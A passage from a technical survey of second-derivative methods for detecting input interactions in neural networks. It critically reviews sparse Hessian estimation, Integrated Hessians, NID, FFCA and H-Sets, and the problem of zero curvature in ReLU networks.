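2. Replace Φ by the soft-thresholded version of Ψ + Λ/c, with λ/c as the threshold.
3. Add c(Ψ − Φ) to Λ.

The algorithm stops when Ψ and Φ differ by at most 0.001 overall and none of the three matrices changes by more than 0.001 between rounds. The published version returns Ψ but thresholds only Φ, so reading the interacting pairs from Φ is safer.

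Step 2 is simple because the penalty and the squared difference both separate by entry, as in the case S = I. Step 1 takes more work. Setting its gradient to zero gives

SΨS + cΨ = Q − Λ + cΦ

This step has a closed-form solution, although Tang and colleagues write that it does not. Let d₁, …, dₚ be the eigenvalues of S. If we express both sides in the eigenvectors of S, entry (i, j) of the left side becomes (dᵢdⱼ + c) times entry (i, j) of Ψ. We can therefore rotate the right side into those coordinates, divide each entry by dᵢdⱼ + c, and rotate back. Wang, Jiang and Zhu (2019) solve the step this way in *Penalized Interaction Estimation for Ultrahigh Dimensional Quadratic Regression*.

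The alternative is an approximate step that needs no eigenvectors. We evaluate the gradient SΨS at the current matrix Ψᵗ and add τ(Ψ − Ψᵗ) to keep the move short, with τ larger than the square of the largest eigenvalue of S. Solving for the new matrix gives

Ψᵗ⁺¹ = (Q − Λᵗ + cΦᵗ + τΨᵗ − SΨᵗS) / (c + τ)

Tang and colleagues print a different formula, with ΦᵗS where the gradient gives SΨᵗS, and τΦᵗ in place of τΨᵗ. In their notation, it contains the Kronecker product S⊗I, although the loss implies S⊗S, the p² × p² matrix that turns the entries of Ψ into those of SΨS. The error is in both the Tang, Fang and Dong (2019) preprint and the journal version. Elsewhere in the article, they correctly give S⊗S as the second derivative of the loss, and their theorems use it.

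The error matters to anyone who programs the method from the article. If the printed update converges, it converges to a matrix satisfying ΦS = Q − Λ. With a weak penalty and plenty of data, that matrix estimates ΣΨ instead of Ψ. In the three-input example, ΣΨ has 0.5 and 0.25 in its third row, so the program would report interactions with an input that has no effect. When the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, ΣΨ = Ψ and the error does no harm in large samples. It is unclear from the article which version produced the simulation results. Tang and colleagues remark that their estimate may not be symmetric and suggest averaging it with its transpose. The correct update keeps a symmetric starting matrix symmetric, but the printed one does not.

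### What the theorems guarantee

Let Ψ* be the true matrix, and let q be the number of nonzero entries in it. Each interacting pair adds two to q, and each squared input adds one.

The main assumption is a restricted eigenvalue condition. For some γ > 0, every error matrix Δ = Ψ − Ψ* in a certain set must satisfy

tr(ΔᵀSΔS) ≥ γ‖Δ‖²

where ‖Δ‖² is the sum of squared entries. In words, any such error must noticeably change SΨS, so that the data can reveal it. This can't hold for every possible Δ when p exceeds n. The eigenvalues of S⊗S are the products dᵢdⱼ, and with n = 100 and p = 300 at most 9,801 of its 90,000 eigenvalues are nonzero. The condition therefore covers only errors concentrated on the true nonzero entries, meaning that the absolute errors elsewhere add up to at most three times those on the true entries. Tang and colleagues show that their estimate always has an error of this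 kind if λ is at least four times the largest absolute entry of SΨ*S − Q.

Under these assumptions, the total absolute error is at most a constant times λq. If the inputs and the response also have sufficiently light tails and the entries of Ψ* are not too large, λ can shrink in proportion to √(log p / n), and then

‖Ψ̂ − Ψ*‖₁ = O(q √(log p / n))

with high probability. The number of inputs enters mainly through its logarithm, so going from 100 inputs to 300 raises the square root by only 11%. Multiplying the number of observations by 100 divides it by 10, which is good news for an auditor who can query a network at will. The bound is of little use if most pairs interact, because q is then close to p². The proof also relies on the identity ΣΨ*Σ = M, which holds for Gaussian inputs and, under certain moment conditions, for some others.

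A small total error doesn't guarantee the right list of pairs, since a false entry can be small. For that, Tang and colleagues need an irrepresentable condition. Let K = S⊗S, and let U be the set of true nonzero entries. For every entry j outside U and some α > 0,

‖K_UU⁻¹ K_Uj‖₁ ≤ 1 − α

The vector inside the norm holds the coefficients for predicting column j of K from the columns of the true entries, using only the rows in U. Their absolute values must add up to less than 1. If this holds and every true entry is large enough relative to λ, the method finds every true entry and no others with probability tending to 1.

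With the population covariance, the three-input example meets the condition, since its largest sum is 0.8. The condition fails for f = x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent with variance 1 and there is a fourth input, x₄, that f ignores but that has correlation 0.6 with both x₁ and x₂. The coefficients for the absent pair (3, 4) are then both 0.6 and sum to 1.2. Even with the exact covariance and unlimited data, the estimator with λ = 0.1 gives 0.86 for each true pair and 0.07 for the false pair (3, 4). A smaller λ shrinks the false entry but doesn't remove it. An auditor can avoid this by querying the network at independent inputs, though these may be unrealistic.

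### Simulations

Tang and colleagues simulate nine models with n = 100 observations and p = 100, 200 or 300 inputs, and repeat each setting 200 times. The inputs are Gaussian, either uncorrelated or with correlation ρ^|i−j| between inputs i and j. They choose λ by ten-fold cross-validation.

They compare their estimator with two others. One is interaction pursuit (IP), which Fan, Kong and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Interaction Pursuit with Feature Screening and Selection*. To find individual inputs that take part in some interaction, IP first ranks inputs by the correlation between the squared input and the squared response. For Y = X₁X₂, neither input is correlated with Y, but X₁² and X₂² are both correlated with Y². IP then runs a penalised regression on all pairs of the top-ranked inputs.

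Hao, Feng and Zhang (2015), in *Model Selection for High Dimensional Quadratic Regression via Regularization*, developed the other rival, RAMP. It gradually weakens a penalty so that more terms enter the model. In its standard form, it considers the product of two inputs only after both have entered by themselves. This rule, called strong heredity, greatly reduces the search but can cause RAMP to miss pure interactions.

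The table gives the percentage of true interactions found, then the percentage of absent interactions wrongly reported. The inputs are uncorrelated and the noise has standard deviation 1.

| Mean function | p | Tang and colleagues | IP | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2: 0.6x₁x₂ + 0.8x₄x₅ | 100 | 98.5 / 0.12 | 54.0 / 0.01 | 2.0 / 0.22 |
| | 300 | 90.0 / 0.17 | 42.5 / 0.04 | 0.0 / 0.00 |
| Model 6: x₁ + x₅ + x₁x₅ | 100 | 98.5 / 0.23 | 98.5 / 0.20 | 99.5 / 0.00 |
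| | 300 | 91.5 / 0.10 | 92.0 / 0.08 | 100.0 / 0.00 |
| Model 9: x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x₉x₁₀ | 100 | 100.0 / 0.33 | 99.2 / 0.26 | 0.8 / 0.02 |
| | 300 | 98.4 / 0.10 | 91.4 / 0.06 | 1.1 / 0.00 |

RAMP beats the other methods on Model 6, where both inputs have strong effects of their own, and almost completely fails on Models 2 and 9, where no input does. Model 7 is Model 6 with the separate effects reduced to 0.1. That change cuts RAMP's detection rate at p = 300 from 100% to 2%, while the sparse Hessian estimator finds the interaction 97.5% of the time. IP is only a few points behind the sparse Hessian estimator on Models 7 and 9, so Tang and colleagues' claim that their method wins by large margins everywhere except on Model 6 holds against RAMP but not against IP.

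The false positive rates look tiny because there are so many absent interactions. With 300 inputs, the upper half of Ψ has 45,150 entries, including the diagonal. A rate of 0.17% on Model 2 means about 77 false entries and fewer than two true ones, so roughly 98% of the reported entries are false. On Model 6, the method reports about 45 false entries and one true one, while RAMP reports at most two false entries. IP's list for Model 2 is shorter but also consists mostly of errors. None of these lists from the sparse Hessian estimator would be acceptable to an auditor who wants a false discovery rate of 0.2, the rate used in the experiments with Diamond.

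The results for Model 9 are also surprisingly good. The variance of Y is 10 in that model, so with 100 observations the entry of Q for an unrelated pair has a standard error of about 0.32. The entry for a true pair has mean 1 and a standard error of about 0.44. A cutoff that admits one unrelated pair in a thousand would have to be near 1, so it would miss about half of the true pairs. With uncorrelated inputs and few surviving entries, the penalized estimator should behave much like a cutoff on Q, though not exactly. The same calculation predicts a detection rate of a little over 80% for Model 2 at p = 300, not far from the reported 90%, but roughly 50% for Model 9, where the reported rate is 98.4%. Someone should rerun Model 9 before relying on its result as evidence that the method works with many interactions.

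### The gene-expression study

Tang and colleagues also use the method to tell breast tumors from normal tissue, using the activity of 12,704 genes in 235 tumor samples and 537 normal ones. They first reduce the genes to 1,000, using a rough estimate of Ψ, and then train on 100 tumor and 150 normal samples, repeating the random split 100 times. The average test error is 6.13% for their method, 7.38% for IP and 8.15% for RAMP. They describe reducing the genes before they describe splitting the samples. If the reduction used all the samples, information about the test samples leaked into training and the reported errors are too low.

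Nobody knows the true interactions in these data, so the study can't show how many of the reported pairs are real. Tang and colleagues are encouraged that BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes linked to breast cancer, appear often. Their method selects BRCA1 with LMO3 most often, in 75 of the 100 splits. They say it also frequently selects BRCA1 with BRCA2, but that pair is missing from their list of the five most frequent. The evidence they cite for the importance of these genes concerns inherited mutations, not a joint effect of two genes' activity levels.

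A similar experiment on Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, gives error rates of 5.58%, 8.90% and 19.72%, in the same order. The test sets contain 24 tumor samples and 387 normal ones, so always answering "normal" would be wrong 5.8% of the time. The best method hardly improves on that, and the other two do worse.

### Rival penalized estimators

Wang and colleagues developed the same estimator at about the same time and called it PIE, for penalized interaction estimation. Their matrix is half of Ψ, and substituting it makes their objective exactly half of the one Tang and colleagues minimize, with the same λ. They add a version that computes Q from the residuals of a linear regression. As with pHd, this usually helps when the response has a linear trend. In a model with three linear terms and 200 inputs, it reduced the average error in the estimated matrix from 0.43 to 0.29.

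Wang and colleagues report far fewer false terms. For Y = 2X₁X₆ + X₆² + 2X₆X₁₀ + noise, with 200 observations of 200 correlated Gaussian inputs, PIE finds 99% of the three true terms and reports 3.7 terms on average, so on average fewer than one is false. The problem is easier than Model 2, with larger coefficients and twice as many observations, but the choice of λ probably matters too. Wang and colleagues use PIE only to select terms, refit those terms by least squares, and choose λ with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises every extra term. Cross-validation chooses λ for good prediction and tends to keep too many terms, so an auditor should avoid using it to decide which pairs to report.

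A better test of PIE on real data uses planted interactions. It adds 100 columns of random noise to 11 chemical measurements of red wines, then adds to the quality score 0.5 times the product of two noise columns and 0.5 times the product of another two. PIE finds both planted interactions in all 100 random samples of 400 wines. The test is easy because the planted inputs are independent of everything else, but an auditor can do the same with a network by adding a known product to its output and checking whether the method finds it. Planting products of strongly correlated inputs would make the test harder and more informative.

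The most direct alternative is the all-pairs lasso, which treats every product of two inputs as a new column in a regression. It needs no Gaussian formula because it computes the squared error of the quadratic fit directly from the data, using sample fourth moments of the inputs where PIE uses products of sample covariances. In the example with three true terms, the all-pairs lasso finds all three and selects 4.6 terms on average. It is slower than PIE and uses far more memory. With 400 observations of 1,000 inputs, Wang and colleagues measured 127 seconds for a standard implementation and 13 for PIE, and with 2,000 inputs the standard implementation ran out of memory.

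Wang, Chen and Jiang (2023), in *HiQR*, removed much of that obstacle. Their algorithm solves the all-pairs problem without storing the columns of products, and it fitted 2,400 inputs at 50 values of λ in about five minutes. They criticize both PIE and the method of Tang and colleagues for relying heavily on assumptions about the distribution of the inputs. HiQR also accepts other penalties, including one that favors low-rank matrices, which could suit a network in which many pairs interact through a few shared directions.

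Heredity rules such as RAMP's have a further drawback for an audit, because they depend on where each input has its zero. Wang and colleagues give the example Y = (1 + X₁)(1 + X₂) + noise, where the inputs are independent with mean −1 and variance 1. Expanding the product gives separate X₁ and X₂ terms, but neither input is correlated with Y. If we centre the inputs at their means, the separate terms disappear and only the product remains. The mixed partial derivative is 1 either way, so moving the zero doesn't affect a method that estimates Ψ directly.

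### Only quadratic functions

The simulated mean functions are linear or quadratic in all nine of Tang and colleagues' models and in the studies of PIE and HiQR. Their Hessians are constant, so no mixed partial derivative changes sign or is nonzero in only one region.

An auditor would not need the estimator for functions like these, because the four-point contrast would give each mixed partial exactly. A sparse estimate of the average Hessian is more likely to be useful for a network whose curvature varies with the input, but these simulations do not test any such function.

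## Which second-derivative measures are used to inspect neural networks?

An auditor who has a trained network can compute its second derivatives directly instead of estimating them from data, although ReLU networks need smoothing first. The auditor still has to decide where to take the derivatives and how to combine them. Researchers have made different choices, and as a result one measure can show an interaction between two inputs where another shows none.

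### Curvature at a point and over a population

The simplest measure is an off-diagonal entry of the raw input Hessian, Hᵢⱼ(x) = ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, at a point x. For f = x₁x₂, H₁₂ is 1 at every point. If we raise input i by a small amount a and input j by a small amount b, the output changes by about Hᵢⱼab more than the sum of the changes from raising each input alone. The entry depends on the inputs' units, so measuring one input in centimeters instead of meters divides it by 100. Entries for different pairs are therefore comparable only if the inputs share a scale.

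Gradient-NID squares the Hessian entry, Hᵢⱼ(x)², which discards the sign of the interaction. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* credits the method to a 2020 paper by Michael Tsang and co-authors on explaining advertising recommendations, and describes it as working inside a smooth model that explains the network near one input. The score therefore measures the smooth model's curvature, and it describes the network only as well as that curvature matches the network's own.

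Friedman and Popescu's measure from 2008 averages the same square over a population. Feature-Function Curvature Analysis (FFCA), a preprint of October 2025, averages the absolute value instead and then adds up all the partners of an input:

interaction score of input i = Σⱼ E|Hᵢⱼ(X)|, summed over all j ≠ i

This gives one number per input. Several weak partners can produce the same score as one strong partner, so an auditor who wants to identify interacting pairs has to look at the separate terms, which FFCA displays as a heatmap.

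To see how much the choice matters, compare x₁x₂ with x₁²x₂, whose mixed partial is 2x₁. The population here is standard Gaussian.

| Measure for the pair | x₁x₂ | x₁²x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Hessian entry at (2, 3) | 1 | 4 |
| Squared entry at (2, 3) | 1 | 16 |
| Average squared entry | 1 | 4 |
| Average absolute entry | 1 | 1.6 |

FFCA first replaces each feature's value with its rank, scaled to between 0 and 1. Rescaling features one at a time can't create or remove an interaction, but it changes the interaction's size. When a feature follows a bell curve, a small step in rank in the tails is a large step in the feature's value, so curvature there counts for more. For a classifier, FFCA differentiates whichever class score is highest at each data point, so the average mixes interactions that belong to different classes.

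All of these measures can miss an interaction when the output is saturated, meaning that it has leveled off and no longer responds to small changes. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, give the example of a network that has learned the XOR function. Its two inputs are each 0 or 1, and its output is high when exactly one of them is 1 and low otherwise. The network's surface is flat around all four possible inputs, so every Hessian entry there is zero, and so is any average over them, squared or not. But if the outputs are exactly 0 and 1, the four-point contrast is

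f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) − f(1, 0) + f(0, 0) = −2

All the curvature lies between the data points. Friedman and Popescu's criterion therefore works only if the population also covers the space in between.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues' remedy is to collect curvature along a straight line. The line starts at a baseline r, an input that stands for the absence of information, and ends at the input x. Their method builds on Integrated Gradients, which divides the change in output, f(x) − f(r), among single inputs. The share of input i is

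φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − rᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(r + α(x − r)) dα

For x₁x₂ with baseline 0, this gives each input x₁x₂/2. At (2, 3), each input receives 3, and the two add up to the full change of 6.

Since φ₁ is itself a function of both inputs, we can apply the same formula to φ₁. That splits the 3 belonging to x₁ into 1.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. Doing the same to φ₂ completes the matrix:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
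| x₁ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| x₂ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

For two different inputs, the general formula is

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − rᵢ)(xⱼ − rⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ Hᵢⱼ(r + αβ(x − r)) dα dβ

In the example Hᵢⱼ is always 1 and αβ averages ¼, so the entry is 2 × 3 × ¼ = 1.5. A diagonal entry uses Hᵢᵢ in the same way and adds a first-derivative term:

(xᵢ − rᵢ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(r + αβ(x − r)) dα dβ

That term supplies the whole 1.5 here, because x₁x₂ has no curvature along either input by itself.

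All the entries add up to f(x) − f(r), a property called completeness. They are in the units of the output, so changing an input's units doesn't affect them. For an additive function, which has no interactions, every off-diagonal entry is zero. The method also detects the negative interaction in XOR. If we represent XOR by the smooth function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ and go from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both off-diagonal entries are −0.5 and both diagonal entries are 0.5, which add up to the correct total of zero. Integrated Gradients gives both inputs zero, the same result as when both are off.

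Janizek and colleagues interpret each diagonal entry of Integrated Hessians as an input's main effect after subtracting its interactions. But x₁x₂ is zero whenever either input is at its baseline, so neither has any effect alone. The four-point contrast therefore assigns all 6 to the interaction, while Integrated Hessians puts only 3 of the 6 off the diagonal. An auditor can use the off-diagonal entries to rank pairs, but they don't measure the share of the output due to interaction.

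The double integral also weights curvature unevenly along the line. If t = αβ, the curvature at a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input has weight −t ln t, which peaks at about 37% of the way and falls to zero at both ends. Integrated Hessians therefore gives no weight to the curvature at the input itself, which is all the raw Hessian measures. The method also excludes curvature away from the line, while the four-point contrast covers the entire rectangle.

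Integrated Gradients and Integrated Hessians both depend on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, illustrates this with x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input ½. With baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, because only x₂ changes. The second baseline is a bigger problem for Integrated Hessians. The factor x₁ − r₁ is zero, so the off-diagonal entry shows no interaction even though the network multiplies the two inputs. When no single baseline is natural, Janizek and colleagues suggest averaging over many baselines from the training set.

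Sarpong and Commey also state that the method requires the function's second derivatives to exist along the path and have finite integrals. They warn that a straight line from a zero baseline can leave the region of the training data, where training did not constrain the network's derivatives. A large entry could therefore reflect behavior on inputs that the network never receives. They describe Integrated Hessians as the unique interaction measure consistent with the rules that Integrated Gradients obeys, citing Theorem 1 of Janizek and colleagues. In the 2020 version of that paper, however, Theorem 1 is about how many points the numerical integration needs. Even with a uniqueness theorem, the auditor would still have to choose the baseline and path.

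In one example from 2020, a language model fine-tuned to judge film reviews rated "this movie was not bad" as positive, and the pair "not" and "bad" had a positive entry. A simpler network rated the sentence as negative and had picked up little of the negation. In another example from that year, "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie," the adjectives also had positive entries with one another, although all of them are negative. One adjective already made the model 99.81% confident that the review was negative, and three more raised that only to 99.84%. Each additional adjective had less room to raise the confidence, and the measure records this as an interaction. An auditor might not care about an interaction that arises only because confidence has an upper limit.

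### Reading the weights instead

Neural Interaction Detection (NID), which Tsang and colleagues published in 2017, uses no derivatives. It looks at each unit in the network's first layer and scores the pair i, j by

z · μ(|wᵢ|, |wⱼ|)

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the unit's weights on the two inputs. The factor z multiplies the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adds up the paths. If no activation function has a slope above 1, z is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit. The function μ is a kind of average. Tsang and colleagues want it to be zero when either weight is zero, and to depend less on the larger weight than on the smaller one. This rules out the ordinary mean and the maximum, but the minimum qualifies. The method then adds up the scores from all the units.

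NID is fast, needs no data once the network is trained, and works on ReLU networks, but it can report interactions that the network doesn't have. Suppose two first-layer units both compute φ(x₁ + x₂), and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, but each unit has z = 1 and a minimum weight of 1, so NID gives the pair (x₁, x₂) a score of 2. Janizek and colleagues object more generally that two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers. A score based on derivatives of the function would be the same for both.

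The full procedure reduces this problem by changing how the network is trained. Tsang and colleagues penalize large weights to suppress unimportant paths, and in one version they give each input its own small side network, so that separate effects do not have to pass through the shared layers. An auditor who receives a finished network cannot change how it was trained and can apply only the scoring step.

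### Early tests with planted interactions

Researchers can check a measure by training a network on artificial data with planted interactions. Tsang and colleagues did this with synthetic functions in 2017 and reported that NID detected interactions significantly better than the leading methods of the time, or about as well, depending on the kind of interaction. These results and those in the 2020 Integrated Hessians paper are old and concern small networks, but the 2020 paper compares several measures directly.

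The more informative of these used five independent standard Gaussian inputs. In the first data set, the outcome was a sum of all ten pairwise products, with coefficients that shrank from 10 to 1 and alternated in sign (10x₁x₂ − 9x₁x₃ + 8x₁x₄ − ...). The second data set replaced each product with the maximum or minimum of the two inputs. Janizek and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on each data set, and both networks explained more than 99% of the variance on held-out data. They computed the rank correlation between each measure and the true interactions, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. "Global" scores average the absolute values over all samples, while "local" scores are for single samples.

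| Measure | Products, global | Products, local | Max/min, global | Max/min, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Raw Hessian | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| NID | 0.855 | – | 0.878 | – |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.794 | 0.002 | −0.285 | 0.000 |

The Shapley interaction index comes from game theory and averages a pair's joint effect over all subsets of the other inputs. Contextual decomposition splits the activations of each layer into parts. The group expected Hessian combines input Hessians over many samples, but the comparison leaves it out because it requires a Bayesian network.

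For an audit of a population, the global columns matter most, and there the average absolute entry of the raw Hessian did as well as Integrated Hessians without needing a baseline. The raw Hessian's very low local score, 0.008, is explained by the difference between a Hessian entry and a contribution. The true contribution of the first pair at a given input is 10x₁x₂, while its Hessian entry is correctly 10. The contribution changes sign from one input to the next and the entry doesn't, so their rankings are unrelated. Multiplying each entry by the two input values would fix this. Janizek and colleagues write that they did this, but a network that fits the products this well would then have scored close to 1. The published score is what one would expect from the unmultiplied Hessian.

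The test has a serious gap for auditing because all ten possible pairs interact, so it can't produce a false alarm. It shows that the measures order real interactions by size, but it doesn't show whether they would separate real interactions from absent ones.

A second test used ten Gaussian inputs and planted interactions in 20 of the 45 possible pairs, with random coefficients. Janizek and colleagues repeated it with five kinds of interaction, including products, cos(xᵢ + xⱼ) and tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ). For each method, they multiplied the highest-ranked interaction in the outcome by random noise, retrained the network, and continued down the ranking. Disrupting a larger interaction raises the error more, so the error climbs faster when the ranking is better. In the main text, they report that Integrated Hessians beat every other method on all five kinds, but in the appendix they report a tie with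 a sampled version of the Shapley index. The Shapley version was far slower, and they estimated that it would need about 1,000 hours for 1,000 samples on a network with 500 inputs. They plot the error curves but don't give a false-alarm rate.

### Planted pairs in Feature-Function Curvature Analysis

The newer tests in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* include inputs that shouldn't interact. One uses an artificial loan data set in which credit history and the number of recent inquiries act through their product, while income and loan purpose have only linear effects. A second version omits both recent inquiries and the product. The table gives the interaction scores of networks trained on each version.

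| Input | With the planted product | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 2.45 | 0.18 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.52 | – |
| Income | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Loan purpose | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Applicant ID (noise) | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The planted pair stands out clearly. In the right-hand column, the true function is additive, so every score should be zero, but the trained network has scores of up to 0.41. Some of this may be real curvature that the network learned by accident, which an audit should report. Any cutoff between 0.41 and 2.45 would separate the planted interaction from the rest, but an auditor wouldn't know that range without running the second version.

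In another loan data set, the interaction scores of the two features planted to interact stayed near zero for the first 60 rounds of training and then rose sharply. The final network explained 99% of the variance, and its heatmap showed a strong interaction only between those two features. A smaller network explained 25%, and its scores didn't identify the pair. If the scores don't show a planted interaction, the measure may have failed or the network may never have learned the interaction.

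The preprint avoids this ambiguity in one experiment by applying FFCA to a formula instead of a trained network. One input has a tiny effect on its own (coefficient 0.1) but also appears in a product with coefficient 8, and FFCA gives it a signature dominated by interaction. Because the formula's derivatives are known exactly, the experiment mainly confirms that the program works.

On a data set with planted interactions and no linear effects, a linear model explained only 0.9% of the variance. FFCA, applied to a small neural network, pointed to one strongly curved input and two interacting ones. Adding the square of the first and the product of the other two to the linear model raised its explained variance to 69.7%.

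These are small demonstrations with few inputs, and the preprint reports no rates of misses or false alarms over repeated runs. Computation is a further limit because the number of Hessian entries grows with the square of the number of inputs. By default, FFCA therefore computes only the diagonal, which contains no interactions.

### From pairs to sets of pixels

An image may have 150,000 inputs, which makes a full Hessian impractical. H-Sets, which Mehrotra and colleagues introduced in April 2026, computes only selected rows. Its aim is a saliency map, an image that marks the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision. The steps are:

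1. Divide the image into regions with a segmentation program, and choose the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score in a region as the seed.
2. Compute the seed's row of the Hessian and add every pixel whose entry exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5.
3. Repeat from the pixels just added until the set is full (2,000 inputs for the ImageNet photographs) or no more qualify.
4. Build five such sets and give each a score.

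The threshold is one-sided, so the method drops even large negative entries, which can mark important interactions. For example, the mixed partial is −1 if the output is x₂(1 − x₁), which is high when pixel 2 is bright and pixel 1 is dark. Images show edges through this kind of contrast. The mixed partial is also −1 when two pixels give redundant evidence, as in x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, where either pixel alone can raise the output to 1. An auditor could include such pairs by applying the threshold to the absolute value.

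Merging can also group inputs that don't interact. Mehrotra and colleagues justify merging by the fact that a group of inputs can interact jointly only if all its pairs interact, but the procedure doesn't check all the pairs. For x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, it starts from x₁, adds x₂, and then adds x₃ because of its link to x₂, even though x₁ and x₃ don't interact.

H-Sets scores each set by averaging the size of the first derivative in the direction of the set's pixels along a path from a baseline, then adding up the results for randomly chosen subsets. It does not use curvature for scoring because Hessian entries fade where the output is saturated. This deals with saturation only in the scoring, since a pair whose Hessian entry is zero at the image will still not pass the threshold, as the XOR example shows. The score also isn't a measure of interaction. Mehrotra and colleagues start from the Harsanyi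 dividend, a game-theoretic formula that for two inputs adds and subtracts terms as the four-point contrast does, but their scoring formula leaves out the minus signs. For the additive function x₁ + x₂, every term is positive, so the pair receives a positive score without interacting.

### Faithful maps and correct pairs

Mehrotra and colleagues evaluate H-Sets mainly by the faithfulness of its maps. Their main test, ROAD, removes the highest-ranked pixels in steps, fills the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and measures how far the classifier's output falls. A larger score means that the map identifies pixels the classifier depends on. This doesn't test whether H-Sets can recover planted pairs, because a map of the most important pixels could be perfectly faithful even for an additive classifier, which has no interactions.

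H-Sets had higher ROAD scores than five other methods on four networks and two image collections, ImageNet and photographs of birds. In an additional comparison, DeepLIFT, which scores inputs individually and ignores interactions, did better than H-Sets on two of the four networks for ImageNet, but H-Sets did better on all four for the bird photographs. The table gives the ImageNet scores, including those for two altered versions of H-Sets.

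| Network | H-Sets | Random seeds | No segmentation | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| ResNet | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| DenseNet | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| MobileNet | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Choosing seeds at random lowers the score on every network, so part of the method's success comes from Integrated Gradients, which uses only first derivatives. The Hessian threshold matters much less. Moving it from 0.1 to 0.8 on MobileNet left the score between 0.37 and 0.41, with no clear trend. Mehrotra and colleagues see this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the score barely depends on which pairs the Hessian selects. Limiting each set to 250 inputs gave 0.42, the best result of any size tried, and 5,000 inputs gave 0.37. A more direct check would be to replace the Hessian step with the pixels that have the largest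 first derivatives and see whether the maps get worse.

The method's shortcut test raises the same issue. In DecoyMNIST, a classifier of handwritten digits learns from images with an added patch that correlates with the correct answer. H-Sets highlights the patch, which is encouraging because its segmentation step might have favored the digit, but the only evidence is a single figure without a score. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the success to curvature and write that their scores come strictly from second derivatives, but their equations use first derivatives. The seed pixel is also the one Integrated Gradients ranks highest, so H-Sets may have found the patch before computing any Hessian entry.

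FFCA's shortcut test relied on first derivatives too. A network learned to classify birds from photographs in which the background usually matched the species. Over 20 rounds of training, the ratio of first-derivative impact at the image's center to that around its edge fell from 1.15 to 0.36, as the network came to depend on the background. The interaction map looked much like the map of first derivatives.

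Each shortcut, a patch or a background, predicts the answer without help from anything else in the image. To test whether a Hessian method can find a learned interaction in an image classifier, one could plant two patches that are uninformative individually but predict the class together, for example by assigning one class to images that contain exactly one of the patches. A method would pass only if it identified the pair.

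## What can be done when a ReLU network's second derivatives are zero?

Many image classifiers, including the ResNet and VGG families, use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z). The input Hessian of such a network's raw score is a matrix of zeros, whatever the network has learned. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures, and networks that use them don't have this problem. But ReLU networks do have interactions, so an auditor needs another way to measure them.

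### Curvature on the kinks

At any input, each ReLU either passes its value through or returns zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants, so its output is linear in the inputs. The switching points divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. The gradient is constant within each region and jumps at the borders, so the Hessian is zero inside the regions and undefined on the borders.

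A randomly drawn input has probability zero of landing exactly on a border. If one does, automatic differentiation software still returns a number, because it sets the ReLU's first and second derivatives to 0 at z = 0. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) points out that this value is a computing convention, not a classical second derivative. It also notes that the Hessian can be nonzero if the network multiplies activations together or normalizes them.

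Using the predicted probability instead of the raw score gives a nonzero Hessian, but an auditor can't rely on it to reveal the interactions a network has learned. *TASTE* (2026) explains that all of that curvature comes from the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. For example, of the scores max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) and max(0, x₁ + x₂), only the second has an interaction. But both equal x₁ + x₂ when the inputs are positive, so their probabilities have identical Hessians there.

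To see what the computed Hessian misses, let f = max(0, x₁ + x₂) with standard Gaussian inputs. The computed Hessian is zero at every sampled input, so its average is zero too. But the four-point contrast with corners at ±1 is

f(1, 1) − f(−1, 1) − f(1, −1) + f(−1, −1) = 2

The moment formula uses only outputs, so it detects the interaction as well. Let s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂, which are independent with variance 2. Since x₁x₂ = (s² − t²)/4 and t² averages 2, the off-diagonal entry is

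E[f(X)X₁X₂] = ¼ E[max(0, s)(s² − 2)] = 1/√(4π) ≈ 0.28

The diagonal entries have the same value, which is also the probability density of s at zero. The average curvature equals this density because the slope of max(0, s) rises by 1 at s = 0. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) gives the general result for one ReLU. Averaging over its input produces a second derivative equal to a density, although the second derivative at each sample is zero almost everywhere.

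This leads to an exact formula for a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σₖ aₖ max(0, wₖᵀx + bₖ). With Gaussian inputs,

Ψ = Σₖ aₖ qₖ(0) wₖwₖᵀ

where qₖ(0) is the density of wₖᵀX + bₖ at zero. An auditor can compute this from the weights and the mean and covariance of the inputs, without sampling. Deeper networks have no such simple formula.

### Smoothing each unit

The most common remedy is to replace every ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation:

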